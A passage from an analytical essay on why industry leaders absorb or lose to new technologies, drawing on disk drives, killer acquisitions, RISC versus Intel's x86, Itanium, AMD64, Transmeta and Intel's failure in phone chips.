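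Kasper Instruments, an established maker, already sold a machine that could separate the mask from the wafer. When customers tried to use it as a proximity aligner and complained, Kasper's engineers blamed the customers' mistakes. They later examined Canon's much more successful proximity aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own machine. A new firm took the lead in each generation: Cobilt in contact aligners, Canon in proximity aligners, Perkin-Elmer in scanners, and GCA and then Nikon in steppers.

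The same industry offers some evidence for both kinds of explanation. Its established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, as the economic models predict. When they did work on radical changes, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers', a difference the models leave out.

### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School emphasized the role of customers. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) drew mainly on makers of hard disk drives. Drives shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and new firms led most of the changes. In 1981 an 8-inch drive for minicomputers held about 60 megabytes. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost four times as much per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for it, but it fitted in a desktop computer. The smaller drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew, until they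 were good enough for minicomputer makers too.

Christensen called such products disruptive and argued that well-run firms miss them because they listen to their best customers. Seagate, the leader in 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985 but shelved the project because its main customers wanted more capacity. Conner Peripherals, founded partly by former Seagate employees, sold 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for portable computers. In chips, the equivalent threat would be a slow, cheap accelerator for buyers the leader does not serve.

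Christensen's cases show that incumbents were late but not which cause mattered most. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using annual trade reports that covered nearly every disk-drive maker in the world. When the changes in drive size are pooled, only about half the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Igami limited the full analysis to the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, because both sizes competed for the same desktop computers, which left 259 yearly observations of firms from 1981 to 1998.

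Igami (2013), a working paper, sets out the method. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers swapped one size of drive for the other, which determines how much an incumbent's new drives would reduce sales of its old ones. Igami then inferred production costs by assuming that each firm chose its output to maximise profit. Together, these estimates give the profit of each kind of firm in each year, for any number of competitors. Finally, Igami modelled firms that look ahead and decide each year whether to enter, adopt the new size, carry on or quit, and searched for the one-off costs that made the decisions in the data most likely.

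These costs were 1.99 for an incumbent and 4.60 for an entrant, in the model's units of money, so incumbents had a cost advantage. But an entrant could recover 4.00 by selling its business, so the innovation itself cost only 0.60. Igami therefore allowed that entrants might be better at innovation itself, even though starting from nothing cost them more.

After fitting the model, Igami could remove one motive at a time. He measured the difference between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

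| Version of the model | Incumbents' lag, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the data | 10.32 |
| Old and new businesses run as separate firms, so no cannibalisation | 5.27 |
| Firms ignore their effect on rivals, so no pre-emption | 16.45 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same one-off cost | 51.73 |

Removing cannibalisation closed about half the gap. In the published version, cannibalisation accounts for at least 57% of it. Pre-emption worked in the opposite direction, as Gilbert and Newbery had predicted. In the model, an incumbent's chance of adopting the new drive peaked at 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, then fell to 1% because a dozen firms were already making it.

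This is the best evidence that the replacement effect matters in practice, and it shows that much of what looks like sluggish management may be sound financial judgment. However, the model assumes that firms correctly foresaw the market's growth, the estimates of one-off costs have no standard errors, and the study covers a single change in a single industry. Disk drives also differ from processors because a computer maker could switch to another supplier's drive without asking its customers to rewrite their programs, so software gave incumbents little protection. A leading chipmaker with a large software library has more time to respond to a new technology.

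Entrants that moved first did not always succeed either. Rodime, a Scottish firm, was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, and in 1986 it obtained a patent on the idea of a drive that size. Several large makers eventually paid for licences, but Rodime stopped manufacturing in 1991, and American courts rejected key parts of its patent in 1995 and 1996. The case fits Teece's account of why innovators often fail to profit from their inventions. The number of makers kept falling, and *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* describes a dozen global producers combining into three between 1996 and 2016.

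### Christensen's other cases

Christensen extended the theory far beyond disk drives, and in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) he and Michael Raynor added dozens of examples. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about four elements of the theory in the 77 cases from that book and *The Innovator's Dilemma*. To avoid leading the experts, they did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

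| Element of the theory | Cases in which the experts disputed it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 24 (31%) |
| The product had become better than customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements. The weakest element was the claim that products outgrow their customers' needs. Even in computing, the experts thought customers usually found a use for extra speed. Buyers of AI chips have done so too, so entering Nvidia's market by the route Christensen described looks harder than it was in disk drives.

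According to EIX, the study relied on the judgement of 82 people, 58% of them academics, for all 77 cases, and expert judgement is fallible. EIX adds that the sample was not random, and that using Christensen's own examples should have favoured his theory. For that reason, the last row of the table is useful for counting absorptions. More than a third of the incumbents did not flounder, even though Christensen and Raynor had compiled the list to illustrate disruption. The share of incumbents that survived is presumably higher across all the new technologies they have faced.

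Christensen's forecasts did no better. In the 1990s he and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives were ignoring the 1.8-inch size and would lose their business to newcomers. By 2015 no one made 1.8-inch drives. The debate over disruptive innovation remains unsettled. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on it, listed the unresolved issues and proposed another definition.

King and Baatartogtokh offer simpler alternatives. In at least 40% of the cases, a change in economies of scale left room for only a few firms, new or old. In at least 30%, entrants outnumbered incumbents, so one of them was likely to find the best approach. The second effect can occur even when the leader sees the new technology's potential. If 20 chip startups each have an independent 5% chance of finding a much better design, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A leader with a 30% chance is six times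 as likely to succeed as any single startup, but it is still more likely to be beaten than to win.

### Buying the winner

A leader that loses a patent race can still buy the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly ruled this out. If firms can sell patents, the firm that is better at research wins the race, and the leader has no reason to outspend it beforehand.

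In the worked example, both sides would gain from a sale of the $40,000 design. If the outsider keeps it, the outsider earns $800 million and the leader earns nothing, while a single owner of both chips would earn $900 million. Any price between $800 million and $900 million therefore leaves both better off. With the $10,000 design, a sale creates no extra profit to split, because the outsider earns the full $2,025 million alone. A sale then makes sense only if the leader has something to add, such as its software or its customers.

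Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until it has the information, and then it no longer needs to pay. Startups face this problem because they have to reveal an idea to sell it. Joshua Gans, David Hsu and Scott Stern tested this in 2002 with a survey of more than 100 startup projects. Startups with patents were more likely to license their technology or sell themselves to established firms instead of competing with them. So were startups with venture capitalists, who know the buyers and can punish one that steals an idea, and startups in industries where new firms would find it costly to build factories or sales forces. The projects were not a random sample, but the pattern explains why startups in some industries plan from the beginning to be bought.

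The buyer may buy a project to shut it down. Suppose finishing the $40,000 design would cost another $600 million, and only one year's profit counts. The outsider would finish it and gain $200 million net. A leader that bought the unfinished project would earn $300 million by completing it, but $400 million by dropping it and selling the old chip. It could pay the outsider anything between $200 million and $400 million, shut the project down, and leave both firms richer. Customers would keep paying $80,000 for a chip, when competition would have lowered the price to $60,000.

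Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for such deals among drug companies and called them killer acquisitions in a 2021 article. Drugs suit the question because regulators and databases track each project from an early stage. When the buyer already sold a competing product, the acquired project was less likely to continue, and the effect was strongest where the buyer faced little competition. They estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Many of these fell just below the size at which American firms had to notify the antitrust authorities. Nobody has a comparable record for chips, where a cancelled design may leave no public trace and buyers often want the engineers more than the product.

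Lemley and Wansley argue in *Coopting Disruption* (2024) that the largest technology companies do this routinely. They observe that no company in twenty years had commercialised a new technology in a way that threatened Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. In their account, these companies gain influence over promising startups by investing in them, ration access to data and networks, and lobby for rules that are harder on small firms. If a startup still becomes a threat, the companies buy it and move its staff to their own projects. Lemley and Wansley's examples include AI, virtual reality and automated driving.

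The mechanism is plausible, but much of it is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. ECGI's *How Big Tech Coopts Disruption and What to Do About It*, a summary of the argument, notes that cooption can look much like competition. An investment in a startup also gives it money it might not have found elsewhere. Nvidia is not among the five companies, though its deal with Groq resembles cooption. Lemley and Wansley (2025) propose making it presumptively illegal for a monopoly to acquire a startup that might compete with it. A rule limited to acquisitions might not cover a deal structured as a licence and job offers.

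Being able to sell their technology also changes what startups try to invent. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* models a small firm that can transfer its technology to a dominant one. Under the model's conditions, the prospect of a sale encourages incremental inventions, which are worth most in the dominant firm's hands, and discourages radical ones that would replace that firm. If that is right, the leader's willingness to buy partly explains a high rate of absorption, because it deters startups from beginning designs that would have displaced the leader.

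### When the theories expect absorption

| Feature of the new design | Favours absorption | Favours displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the leader's current product | Leaves it worth selling | Makes it obsolete |
| Likelihood that rivals will succeed | High and visible early | Low or uncertain until late |
| Engineering knowledge needed | Close to what the leader does now | Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement |
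| Software, sales and service | Customers need the leader's | The newcomer can build its own or do without |
| First buyers | The leader's best customers | People the leader does not serve |
| Sale of the startup | Patents or investors protect the seller, and regulators allow it | The idea is hard to protect, or regulators block the deal |

The theories make the same prediction when a design falls wholly on one side of this table. IBM's change from tubes to transistors, which kept its programs and customers, fell almost entirely on the absorption side.

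Many startups' AI accelerators may be radical enough to discourage the market leader from developing them, and still be hard to sell without the leader's software and customers. Arrow and Reinganum would then expect a startup to invent such a chip, and Teece, together with Gans, Hsu and Stern, would expect the leader to end up with it. In that case, the leader could spend little on its own radical designs and still keep its market, provided that the startup was willing to sell to it.

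The leader does not have the advantage Teece described if the newcomer's customers write their own software, because those customers do not need the leader's libraries. A customer that designs a chip for its own use also has no reason to sell the design to its former supplier.

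## RISC against Intel's x86, 1980 to 2007

The first buyers of RISC processors were engineers and scientists who could mostly do without software written for Intel's x86 instruction set. Their workstations ran Unix, an operating system written in C, and they could recompile many of their programs for a new instruction set. Sun, MIPS, Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM and DEC all sold them RISC machines, and for about fifteen years RISC chips were the fastest microprocessors available. Intel nevertheless kept the PC market, and by 2000 x86 also led in small servers.

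David Patterson of Berkeley and David Ditzel of Bell Laboratories made the case for the reduced instruction set computer (RISC) in 1980 and labelled the existing designs complex instruction set computers (CISC). Patterson (2013) recalls in *RISC versus CISC Wars in the PrePC and PC Eras* that their examples of CISC included DEC's VAX and Intel's 8086.

Instruction sets had grown complex because microprogramming, the technique behind System/360, made new instructions easy to add. The first VAX had about 34 times as much microprogram memory as its predecessor. But programmers were moving from writing machine instructions by hand to languages like C, and compilers rarely chose the elaborate instructions. Joel Emer and Douglas Clark of DEC found that a fifth of the VAX's instructions took up 60% of its microprograms but accounted for 0.2% of its running time. At IBM, John Cocke's group restricted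 a compiler to the 360's simplest instructions, and programs ran up to three times faster.

A RISC processor keeps only the simple instructions and runs them directly, without microprograms. They are all the same length, and only loads and stores touch memory, which makes it easy to start one instruction before the previous one finishes, a technique known as pipelining. If each instruction takes five steps of one clock cycle each, a processor that runs them one at a time needs 500 cycles for 100 instructions, while one that starts a new instruction every cycle needs 104. Pipelining is harder on an x86 processor because its instructions can be from 1 to 16 bytes long, and it has to work out where one ends before it can start on the next.

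The trade-off fits in one formula:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

CISC tries to reduce the number of instructions. RISC accepts more of them in return for fewer cycles on each.

Dileep Bhandarkar and Clark measured the tradeoff in *Performance from Architecture* (1991). Both were DEC engineers, and Clark had co-written DEC's reply to the 1980 RISC paper, so they had no reason to favor RISC. They counted instructions and cycles for nine standard test programs on two machines with similar pipelines and cycle times, DEC's VAX 8700 and the MIPS M/2000.

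| Average over nine programs | VAX 8700 | MIPS M/2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the same work | 100 | 217 |
| Cycles per instruction | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Total cycles | 988 | 371 |

The MIPS machine executed more than twice as many instructions as the VAX, but the VAX took 2.7 times as many cycles on average. That ratio ranged from 1.8 on one program to 3.7 on another. Two machines can't represent all RISC and CISC designs, and compilers account for some of the difference, but these caveats are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Bhandarkar and Clark suggested that the VAX might lag by some years, because a CISC chip could adopt each new technique later than a RISC chip. DEC released its own RISC processor, the Alpha, in 1992.

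### How Intel took in the idea

Intel showed it could build a RISC chip with the i860, which was among the fastest processors in the world when it appeared in 1989. But the i860 could not run PC software, and it sold only in niches. To use RISC in PCs, Intel had to put the useful part of it into a chip that still ran x86 programs.

Intel's Pentium Pro, known during development as the P6, translates x86 instructions into simpler ones before executing them. According to Gwennap's February 1995 article, *Intel's P6 Uses Decoupled Superscalar Design*, the chip's decoders produce instructions of a fixed length, which Intel called micro-operations. An x86 instruction that adds a register to a number in memory becomes four of these: load the number, add, work out the address for the result, and store it. Most common instructions need only one, and Intel put the average at 1.5 to 2 per x86 instruction.

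The micro-operations then wait in a pool of up to 20, and each cycle the chip can start as many as five whose inputs are ready, whatever their order in the program. On the earlier Pentium, an instruction waiting for data from main memory held up everything behind it. The P6 carries on with later instructions that don't need that data. A 40-entry buffer holds the results and releases them in program order, so programs produce the same results as on the older chip. The buffer also serves as 40 extra registers, the fast storage slots inside a processor. The x86 instruction set provides only eight, so programs keep reusing them, and the extra registers keep one use from delaying the next. Intel estimated that the P6 would do about 40% more work per cycle than the Pentium.

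Little of this was new, and not all of it came from RISC. Intel said in its tour of the chip that some of the techniques came from mainframes and some from university research. Smaller makers of x86 chips were also translating instructions into simple operations, and NexGen was selling such a chip in 1994. But Tech Monitor noted that Intel had begun its redesign in 1990, so it was not simply following them. Robert Colwell, one of the P6's lead architects, had been a critic of RISC claims. *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, a 1985 article he wrote with Hitchcock and colleagues, advised designers to decide which jobs belong in hardware and which in software without worrying whether the result counted as RISC. The P6 is close to what that advice would produce.

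Translation cost Intel a lot of silicon. Gwennap compared the P6 with the MIPS R10000, a RISC chip with a similar internal design and a similar manufacturing process:

| Estimates, February 1995 | Intel P6 | MIPS R10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors for logic | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| All transistors | 5.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Fast memory on the chip | 16 KB | 64 KB |
| Chip area | 306 mm² | 298 mm² |
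| Clock speed | 133 MHz | 200 MHz |
| Integer speed (SPECint92) | 200 | over 300 |

The MIPS designers devoted to memory the resources that Intel needed for translating instructions. Gwennap expected the MIPS chip to be at least 50% faster than Intel's on integer work, which includes most office software.

Yet the Pentium Pro that went on sale that November took the integer lead from the Alpha. Its fastest version ran at 200 MHz because Intel had moved it to a finer manufacturing process. A December editorial in Microprocessor Report, the trade newsletter that had carried Gwennap's article, attributed Intel's lead mainly to manufacturing and said RISC chips were still faster when made on the same process. In 1997 Bhandarkar, who had since joined Intel, published a comparison that put the Pentium Pro at 80 to 90% of the performance of DEC's Alpha 21164 on integer programs. The Alpha was more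 than twice as fast on programs heavy in floating-point arithmetic, which matters in science and engineering. RISC's lead on integer work had shrunk from a factor of 2.7, between the MIPS machine and the VAX, to between 11 and 25%.

### Why the cost of compatibility shrank

Patterson uses the term "CISC tax" for what a chip needed in order to run x86 instructions, including translation hardware, a longer pipeline, and microprograms for the complex instructions that old software still used. The tax fell as a share of the chip because the rest of the chip grew. The P6's 2.2 million extra logic transistors were 40% of its total. *Microprocessor Report* estimated that transistor counts tripled every four years. At that rate, the same 2.2 million transistors would have been 13% of a chip after four years and 4% after eight. Later decoders were larger, but caches grew much faster.

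Intel also had the advantage of selling far more chips. Patterson notes that Intel's factories were ahead of those the RISC companies could use, which hid some of x86's overhead, and PC sales paid for those factories. Volume also lowered the design cost per chip. Suppose a team of 500 engineers costs $100 million a year and needs four years to design a processor. That is $4 per chip spread over 100 million chips, but $400 per chip spread over a million workstation chips, more than the $320 that Gwennap estimated for manufacturing an R10000. Higher volume likewise spread the cost of a new factory, more than $1 billion by the mid-1990s, over more chips.

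The RISC companies also divided their own market. A software house that wanted to sell to all Unix users had to compile and test its product for Alpha, HP's PA-RISC, MIPS, IBM's Power and Sun's SPARC, while a PC program needed only one version. DEC tried to avoid this problem with FX!32, software that translated x86 programs to run on Alpha. *Microprocessor Report* suggested that such translators might make the instruction set unimportant by the end of the decade, but few PC buyers took the chance to leave x86.

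The end of DEC's Alpha processor involved copying, outpacing and acquisition. In 1997 DEC sued Intel, alleging that the Pentium and Pentium Pro infringed ten of its patents. They settled within months, and Intel agreed to pay about $700 million for DEC's chip factory. In 2001 Compaq, which by then owned DEC, gave up the Alpha and transferred much of its technology and many of its engineers to Intel. But Intel had started on the Pentium Pro two years before the Alpha appeared, so the chip's simple internal instructions can't have come from the Alpha. They came from a decade of published work. Intel bought most of what it got from the Alpha after the contest was over, so the case supports the weak form of the claim better than the strong one.

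### Measuring the instruction set again

By 2013 Arm, a RISC design, dominated the phone market, and many people credited its low power use to its instruction set. *Power Struggles* (Blem, Menon and Sankaralingam, 2013) tested this on two Arm processors, the Cortex-A8 and A9, and two Intel processors, the low-power Atom and a desktop i7. The study ran 26 phone, desktop and server workloads with the same operating system and compiler, and measured time, instruction counts and power.

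Intel's i7 was between 5 and 102 times as fast as Arm's Cortex-A9, but the chips ran at very different clock speeds. Counted in cycles, and leaving out a few extreme programs, the average gap was at most 2.5 times. Instruction counts had differed twofold between the MIPS machine and the VAX, but they were similar on Arm and x86 because the compiler mostly picked simple x86 instructions, which usually became fewer than 1.3 micro-operations each. Blem and colleagues traced the remaining differences to features a designer can put in either kind of chip, such as larger caches and better prediction of which way a program will branch. The i7, for instance, could track thousands of branches and the A9 only 512.

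The power measurements led to the same conclusion. The i7 drew about 20 times as much power as the A9, but it was a desktop chip. The Atom and the Cortex-A8 were a fairer comparison, and after adjustment for clock speed and manufacturing process, the Atom drew 0.6 times as much power as the Arm chip.

Patterson (2013), in *RISC versus CISC Wars in the PostPC Eras*, read the evidence differently. He cited 2010 figures in which Arm and MIPS designs used 40 to 50% less energy for their clock speed than x86 and took up a third to a quarter of the area. Those figures compare finished products, which differ in much more than their instruction sets. After scaling both chips to the same process, Blem and colleagues put the Atom at 9.7 mm² and the Cortex-A9 at 8.5 mm², a difference of 14%. Their method separates the causes better, though four chips is a small sample. They also limit their result to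 processors at least as fast as the A8. They say the overhead of the full x86 instruction set would be far too high for the tiny controllers inside appliances, which run on thousandths of a watt. Cole (2015), in *RISC vs CISC*, reported that a later version of the study added MIPS chips and reached the same conclusion.

RISC's simple instruction set gave it an advantage equal to years of progress in 1991, but by 2013 designers had enough transistors to make that advantage irrelevant in all but the smallest chips.

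### Itanium

Intel was already planning to replace x86 when the Pentium Pro reached the market. In 1994 it joined HP to develop a 64-bit instruction set, which became Itanium. PCs then used 32-bit addresses, which can refer to only 2³² bytes, or 4 gigabytes, and large databases were going to need more. A new instruction set would also have shut out AMD, which was licensed to make x86 chips.

Itanium moved work from the chip to the compiler. The Pentium Pro uses hardware to find instructions that can run at the same time, and this hardware becomes disproportionately expensive as the chip tries to run more of them at once. On Itanium the compiler finds them in advance and marks them in the program, so the chip can leave out much of that hardware. This works well for scientific programs, which repeat the same arithmetic in a predictable pattern, but badly for most other software, because a compiler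 can't know which way a branch will go or which data will be slow to arrive from memory. The Pentium Pro gets this information as the program runs and works around the delay. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later said that the compilers Itanium needed were practically impossible to write.

The first Itanium arrived in 2001, years late, and ran existing x86 programs slowly. The research firm IDC had forecast in 2000 that Itanium servers would bring in $28 billion in 2004. They brought in $1.4 billion, about 5% of that, according to Neowin's *Intel misses Itanium sales mark by $26.6bn*. Computable's *Verkoop Itanium servers ver beneden peil* (2005) gives $1.5 billion from 33,623 servers, up from $479 million and 18,730 servers in 2003. HP sold 76% of the machines, so the rest of the industry had hardly adopted Itanium. Intel kept making the chips until 2021.

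Itanium failed, but it still helped Intel by removing competitors. HP planned to replace its own PA-RISC with Itanium, and *Itanium a cautionary tale* credits the chip with ending Compaq's Alpha and Silicon Graphics' MIPS line as well. These companies gave up working processors at least partly because they believed forecasts like IDC's. Their customers then had to move their software anyway, and many moved to x86 servers, most of which had Intel processors.

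### AMD's 64-bit x86

AMD solved the address problem by extending x86 instead of creating a new instruction set. The extension, AMD64, widened the registers to 64 bits and doubled the number of general-purpose registers to 16. Existing 32-bit programs ran at full speed on the same chip, and customers could move to 64-bit software one program at a time, much as IBM's emulation had let 1401 owners move to System/360. AMD's first server chip to use AMD64, Opteron, came out in April 2003.

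Intel also knew how to extend x86 to 64 bits. Markoff and Lohr (2002), in *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy*, reported that it had a fallback project called Yamhill in case Itanium failed. Colwell wrote years later that the Pentium 4 already contained Intel's own version of 64-bit x86, but that Intel had disabled it for fear of damaging Itanium. Fear of cannibalisation clearly held Intel back, which is odd because Itanium had barely begun to sell.

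The delay let AMD set the standard. Microsoft and the developers of Linux, a free operating system, wrote 64-bit versions for AMD's instructions. The Register (2004) reported in January that IDC had cut its forecast of 2007 Itanium sales from $8.7 billion to $7.5 billion and expected pressure from Opteron. The next month Intel announced that its own Xeon server chips would run 64-bit x86 code, using instructions almost identical to AMD's, which a patent cross-licence between the two companies allowed. That September, Slashdot's *HP Terminates Itanium Workstations* reported that Intel expected to ship just over 100,000 Itaniums in all of 2004, while AMD expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million AMD64 chips in the last quarter alone.

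AMD's share of x86 server chips reached about a quarter in 2006. It then fell as Intel released its faster Core processors, which descended from the Pentium Pro and were made on a better manufacturing process than AMD's. Intel had absorbed the breakthrough within about three years, but it lost market share because of the delay and had to adopt AMD's definition of x86.

### Transmeta

Ditzel, Patterson's co-author in 1980, founded Transmeta in 1995 to take translation further. The Pentium Pro translated x86 instructions in hardware every time it fetched them, while Transmeta's Crusoe chip, announced in January 2000, used software. A program called Code Morphing translated stretches of x86 code into the chip's own long instructions, each holding several operations, and kept the results in memory for reuse. It spent more effort on the stretches that ran most often. The chip had no decoders or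 reordering hardware, so it was small and could run on about a watt, which suited it to light laptops. Sony and Fujitsu both used it.

Crusoe ran existing PC software, so it avoided Itanium's problem, but it was slower than Intel's chips, especially on code it had not yet translated. Its power savings also had a limited effect on battery life, because a laptop's screen, disk and memory use power too. If a laptop draws 15 watts and its processor accounts for 3 of them, halving the processor's power use saves 1.5 watts and lengthens battery life by 11%.

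Intel responded with low-voltage versions of the Pentium III in 2001 and with the Pentium M, designed for laptops, in 2003. Transmeta had supply problems with its second generation and never made a profit from chips. It had largely stopped selling them by 2005, and in 2006 it sued Intel for infringing ten patents. Intel settled in October 2007 for $150 million at once and $20 million a year for five years, in return for a licence. The $250 million total was small for Intel, which had sales of more than $38 billion that year. In October 2008, Microprocessor Report (2008) listed Ditzel, a speaker at a conference, as an Intel employee.

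### Did RISC lose?

*Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* concludes from this period that software and volume outweigh technical superiority in deciding who wins. Patterson argues that Intel won by adopting RISC inside its chips, and that RISC proper came back once phones created a market without old PC software. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since the first is about companies and the second is about a design principle.

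John Mashey, one of the designers of the MIPS architecture, had already objected to half of Patterson's reading. In *John Mashey on RISC/CISC*, he warned against describing fast x86 chips as RISC inside, because designers of fast machines had always used pipelines and caches when they could afford them. An IBM mainframe had a cache in 1969. He has a point about those techniques, and out-of-order execution is also a mainframe idea of the 1960s. But the P6's micro-operations have a fixed length and access memory only through loads and stores, as RISC advocates had wanted. RISC's idea of what hardware should execute won, but its proposal that compilers should see those simple instructions directly failed on the PC, because the PC's software was already compiled.

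Chipmakers needed to run PC software to compete for the PC at all, and manufacturing then decided which x86 maker led. The i860 and Itanium had Intel's money and factories but could not run PC software well, and both failed. NexGen, AMD and Cyrix made chips that ran PC software, and NexGen and AMD used internal translation like Intel's, but all three lacked Intel's factories and took only small shares in the 1990s. The RISC companies lacked PC software, and only IBM and DEC had factories comparable to Intel's.

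RISC companies could not charge for the RISC design principle, which was public from 1980. Intel could apply it inside its processors without changing the x86 instruction set, so its customers did not have to do anything. AMD64, AMD's 64-bit extension of x86, was different because software had to use the new instructions directly. Once Microsoft had written Windows for them, Intel could not substitute its own version, and its PC processors have used AMD's 64-bit instructions ever since.

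## Phones and Bitcoin mining: markets the leaders lost, 2005 to 2020

While Apple was planning the iPhone, Intel owned a line of phone chips based on Arm, the technology that would later displace it. Intel had acquired the line from DEC as part of the settlement of their patent dispute and renamed it XScale. In June 2006, about six months before Apple showed the iPhone, Intel sold the business to the chip company Marvell for $600 million.

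### Why Arm suited phones

Arm began in 1990 as a joint venture of Apple, the chip firm VLSI and the British computer maker Acorn. It designs an instruction set and processor cores, the parts of a chip that run programs, but makes no chips. Other companies pay for a licence and a royalty on each chip, add their own circuits, and hire a foundry to make the chip. A supplier such as Qualcomm could therefore put the processor, the graphics and the modem (the radio that connects a phone to the mobile network) on one chip, which saved space, money and battery power. Intel sold finished processors, so customers could not add their own circuits.

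An Intel processor could sell for $100, while an Arm-based chip might sell for $10 and often cost less than a dollar, according to The Atlantic's 2013 profile of Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive from 2005 to 2013 (preserved as MacSurfer's *Paul Otellini's Intel*). By then, more than 95% of smartphones used Arm designs. Phone makers also liked having a choice of suppliers, since one unhappy with Qualcomm could switch to Nvidia and keep the same instruction set. Arm kept its royalties low to preserve that choice. Its incoming chief executive, Simon Segars, said that Arm could earn more for a while by raising royalties, but that its customers would then weaken or leave.

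Arm chips also used little power, though measurements by Blem and colleagues suggest the instruction set was not the main reason. Arm's licensees had spent years making cheap, low-power chips for cars, hard drives and other equipment, while Intel's customers paid for speed.

### The iPhone order

Otellini told The Atlantic that Apple wanted a chip at a certain price, "and not a nickel more", and that this price was below Intel's forecast cost. Intel lost or declined the order, depending on how one sees it. The forecast was wrong, and sales were 100 times what anyone had expected. Stratechery's *Paul Otellini's Intel* infers that the chip was an XScale, because no x86 chip of the time could have fitted in a phone. The dates support this. Apple chose Intel for the Mac in 2005, Intel still owned XScale until mid-2006, and the first Atom came out in 2008.

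If the inference is right, Intel lost the iPhone because it would not accept a low price on an uncertain volume, not because it was tied to x86. XScale had also been a disappointing business. Forbes' *Intel plots comeback* (2007) reports that phone software was patchy compared with the PC's and that the chips cost more to make than Intel had expected, because it had to rework its manufacturing processes. Otellini told Forbes that phones "didn't play to any of our strengths."

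He did see where prices were going. In 2005 he drew his managers a chart of the industry's history, in which annual computer sales reached 100 million once the price fell to $1,000, and 300 million at $600 to $700. The next step on the chart was a billion devices at $100 each, and Intel would need to make chips for $10. He thought it took the company until about 2011 to accept this.

The chart may help explain the delay. At $650 each, 300 million PCs come to $195 billion a year, while a billion devices at $100 come to $100 billion. A billion $10 chips would bring in $10 billion, less than a third of the 2014 revenue of Intel's PC group. A manager who believed the chart had good reason to assign the next engineer to PCs. The chart did not reflect that people would pay several hundred dollars for a phone.

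### Atom and the tablet subsidy

Intel responded by making smaller x86 chips. It released Atom phone chips in 2011 and new generations in 2013 and 2015, each on a finer manufacturing process, but few phone makers bought them. The first Intel-based phone in the United States came out only in 2014, according to Intel's *2014 Annual Report*.

Tablets went better, because Intel paid for the business. A maker that chose an Intel chip often had to spend more on the rest of the device, and from November 2013 Intel covered the difference, as AnandTech's *Intel Reports Record Q4 And Full Year Revenue* explains. The scheme's name was "contra revenue", because the payments reduced the revenue Intel reported. Intel set a goal of 40 million tablets for 2014 and shipped chips for 46 million. The costs appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2015):

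| $ million | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile group, revenue | 1,375 | 202 |
| Mobile group, operating loss | 3,148 | 4,206 |
| PC group, operating profit | 11,751 | 14,635 |

Intel's mobile group had negative revenue in the last quarter of 2014. Its loss for the year was equal to $91 per tablet chip shipped, though its budget also covered phone chips and modems.

Intel then tried to copy its competitors' methods. Under its SoFIA programme, it worked with two Chinese chip firms, Rockchip and Spreadtrum, on cheap chips that combined Atom cores with Intel modems, and had outside foundries make them. Smith and Cutress (2016), in *Intel's Changing Future*, took this as an admission that Intel could not compete at the low end with its usual margins. The programme ran late, by up to a year on some estimates. In April 2016 Intel cancelled both SoFIA and Broxton, its next high-end phone chip,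 when Broxton was probably months from release. It kept making phone modems, mostly for Apple, but announced in 2019 that it would leave that business too.

### Why a capable firm failed

Missing software only partly explains Intel's failure in phones. Intel's great advantage in PCs was the stock of programs that ran only on x86. Those programs were worth nothing on phones, where Intel competed as an ordinary supplier. But x86 was not a handicap there either. Phones compiled most Android apps for their own processors, and Intel supplied software to translate the rest. The 46 million tablets suggest that x86 worked well enough at a low enough price, although some of them ran Windows.

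Margins mattered most at the start. Intel's gross margin was 63.7% in 2014. At that margin, a $10 chip has to cost $3.63 to make, and Intel's factories could use the same silicon for PC and server processors that sold for much more. Otellini similarly objected to licensing x86 the way Arm licensed its designs, saying it would leave Intel "about a third the size". This is a variant of the replacement effect, in which phone chips took few sales from Intel's PC chips but competed with them for engineers and factory space.

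By the time Intel was willing to lose money on phone chips, the best customers were no longer available. *While the Intel board was firing Paul Otellini* (2012), a commentary on the technology blog I, Cringely, points out that Apple and Samsung, the two largest makers of expensive phones, already designed their own processors and would never buy Intel's. It also says that Intel twice discussed buying Qualcomm and twice walked away, a claim that is hard to check.

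That left phone makers who bought chips from suppliers, and for them the modem was a serious problem. Fox Business' *Intel Corporation Kills SoFIA and Broxton* argues that even if Broxton had matched the speed of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, it would still have lacked a built-in modem, while the Snapdragon had an excellent one. Tablets mostly connected by Wi-Fi and did not need a modem, which probably helps explain why Intel did better in that market.

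The order of these causes matters for judging other incumbents. Intel might have stayed in phones if it had accepted Apple's price for the iPhone chip. By 2014, more than $4 billion a year was not enough to get it back in, because Apple and Samsung had no reason to return and Qualcomm had already spent years developing modems.

### Arm returns to the PC

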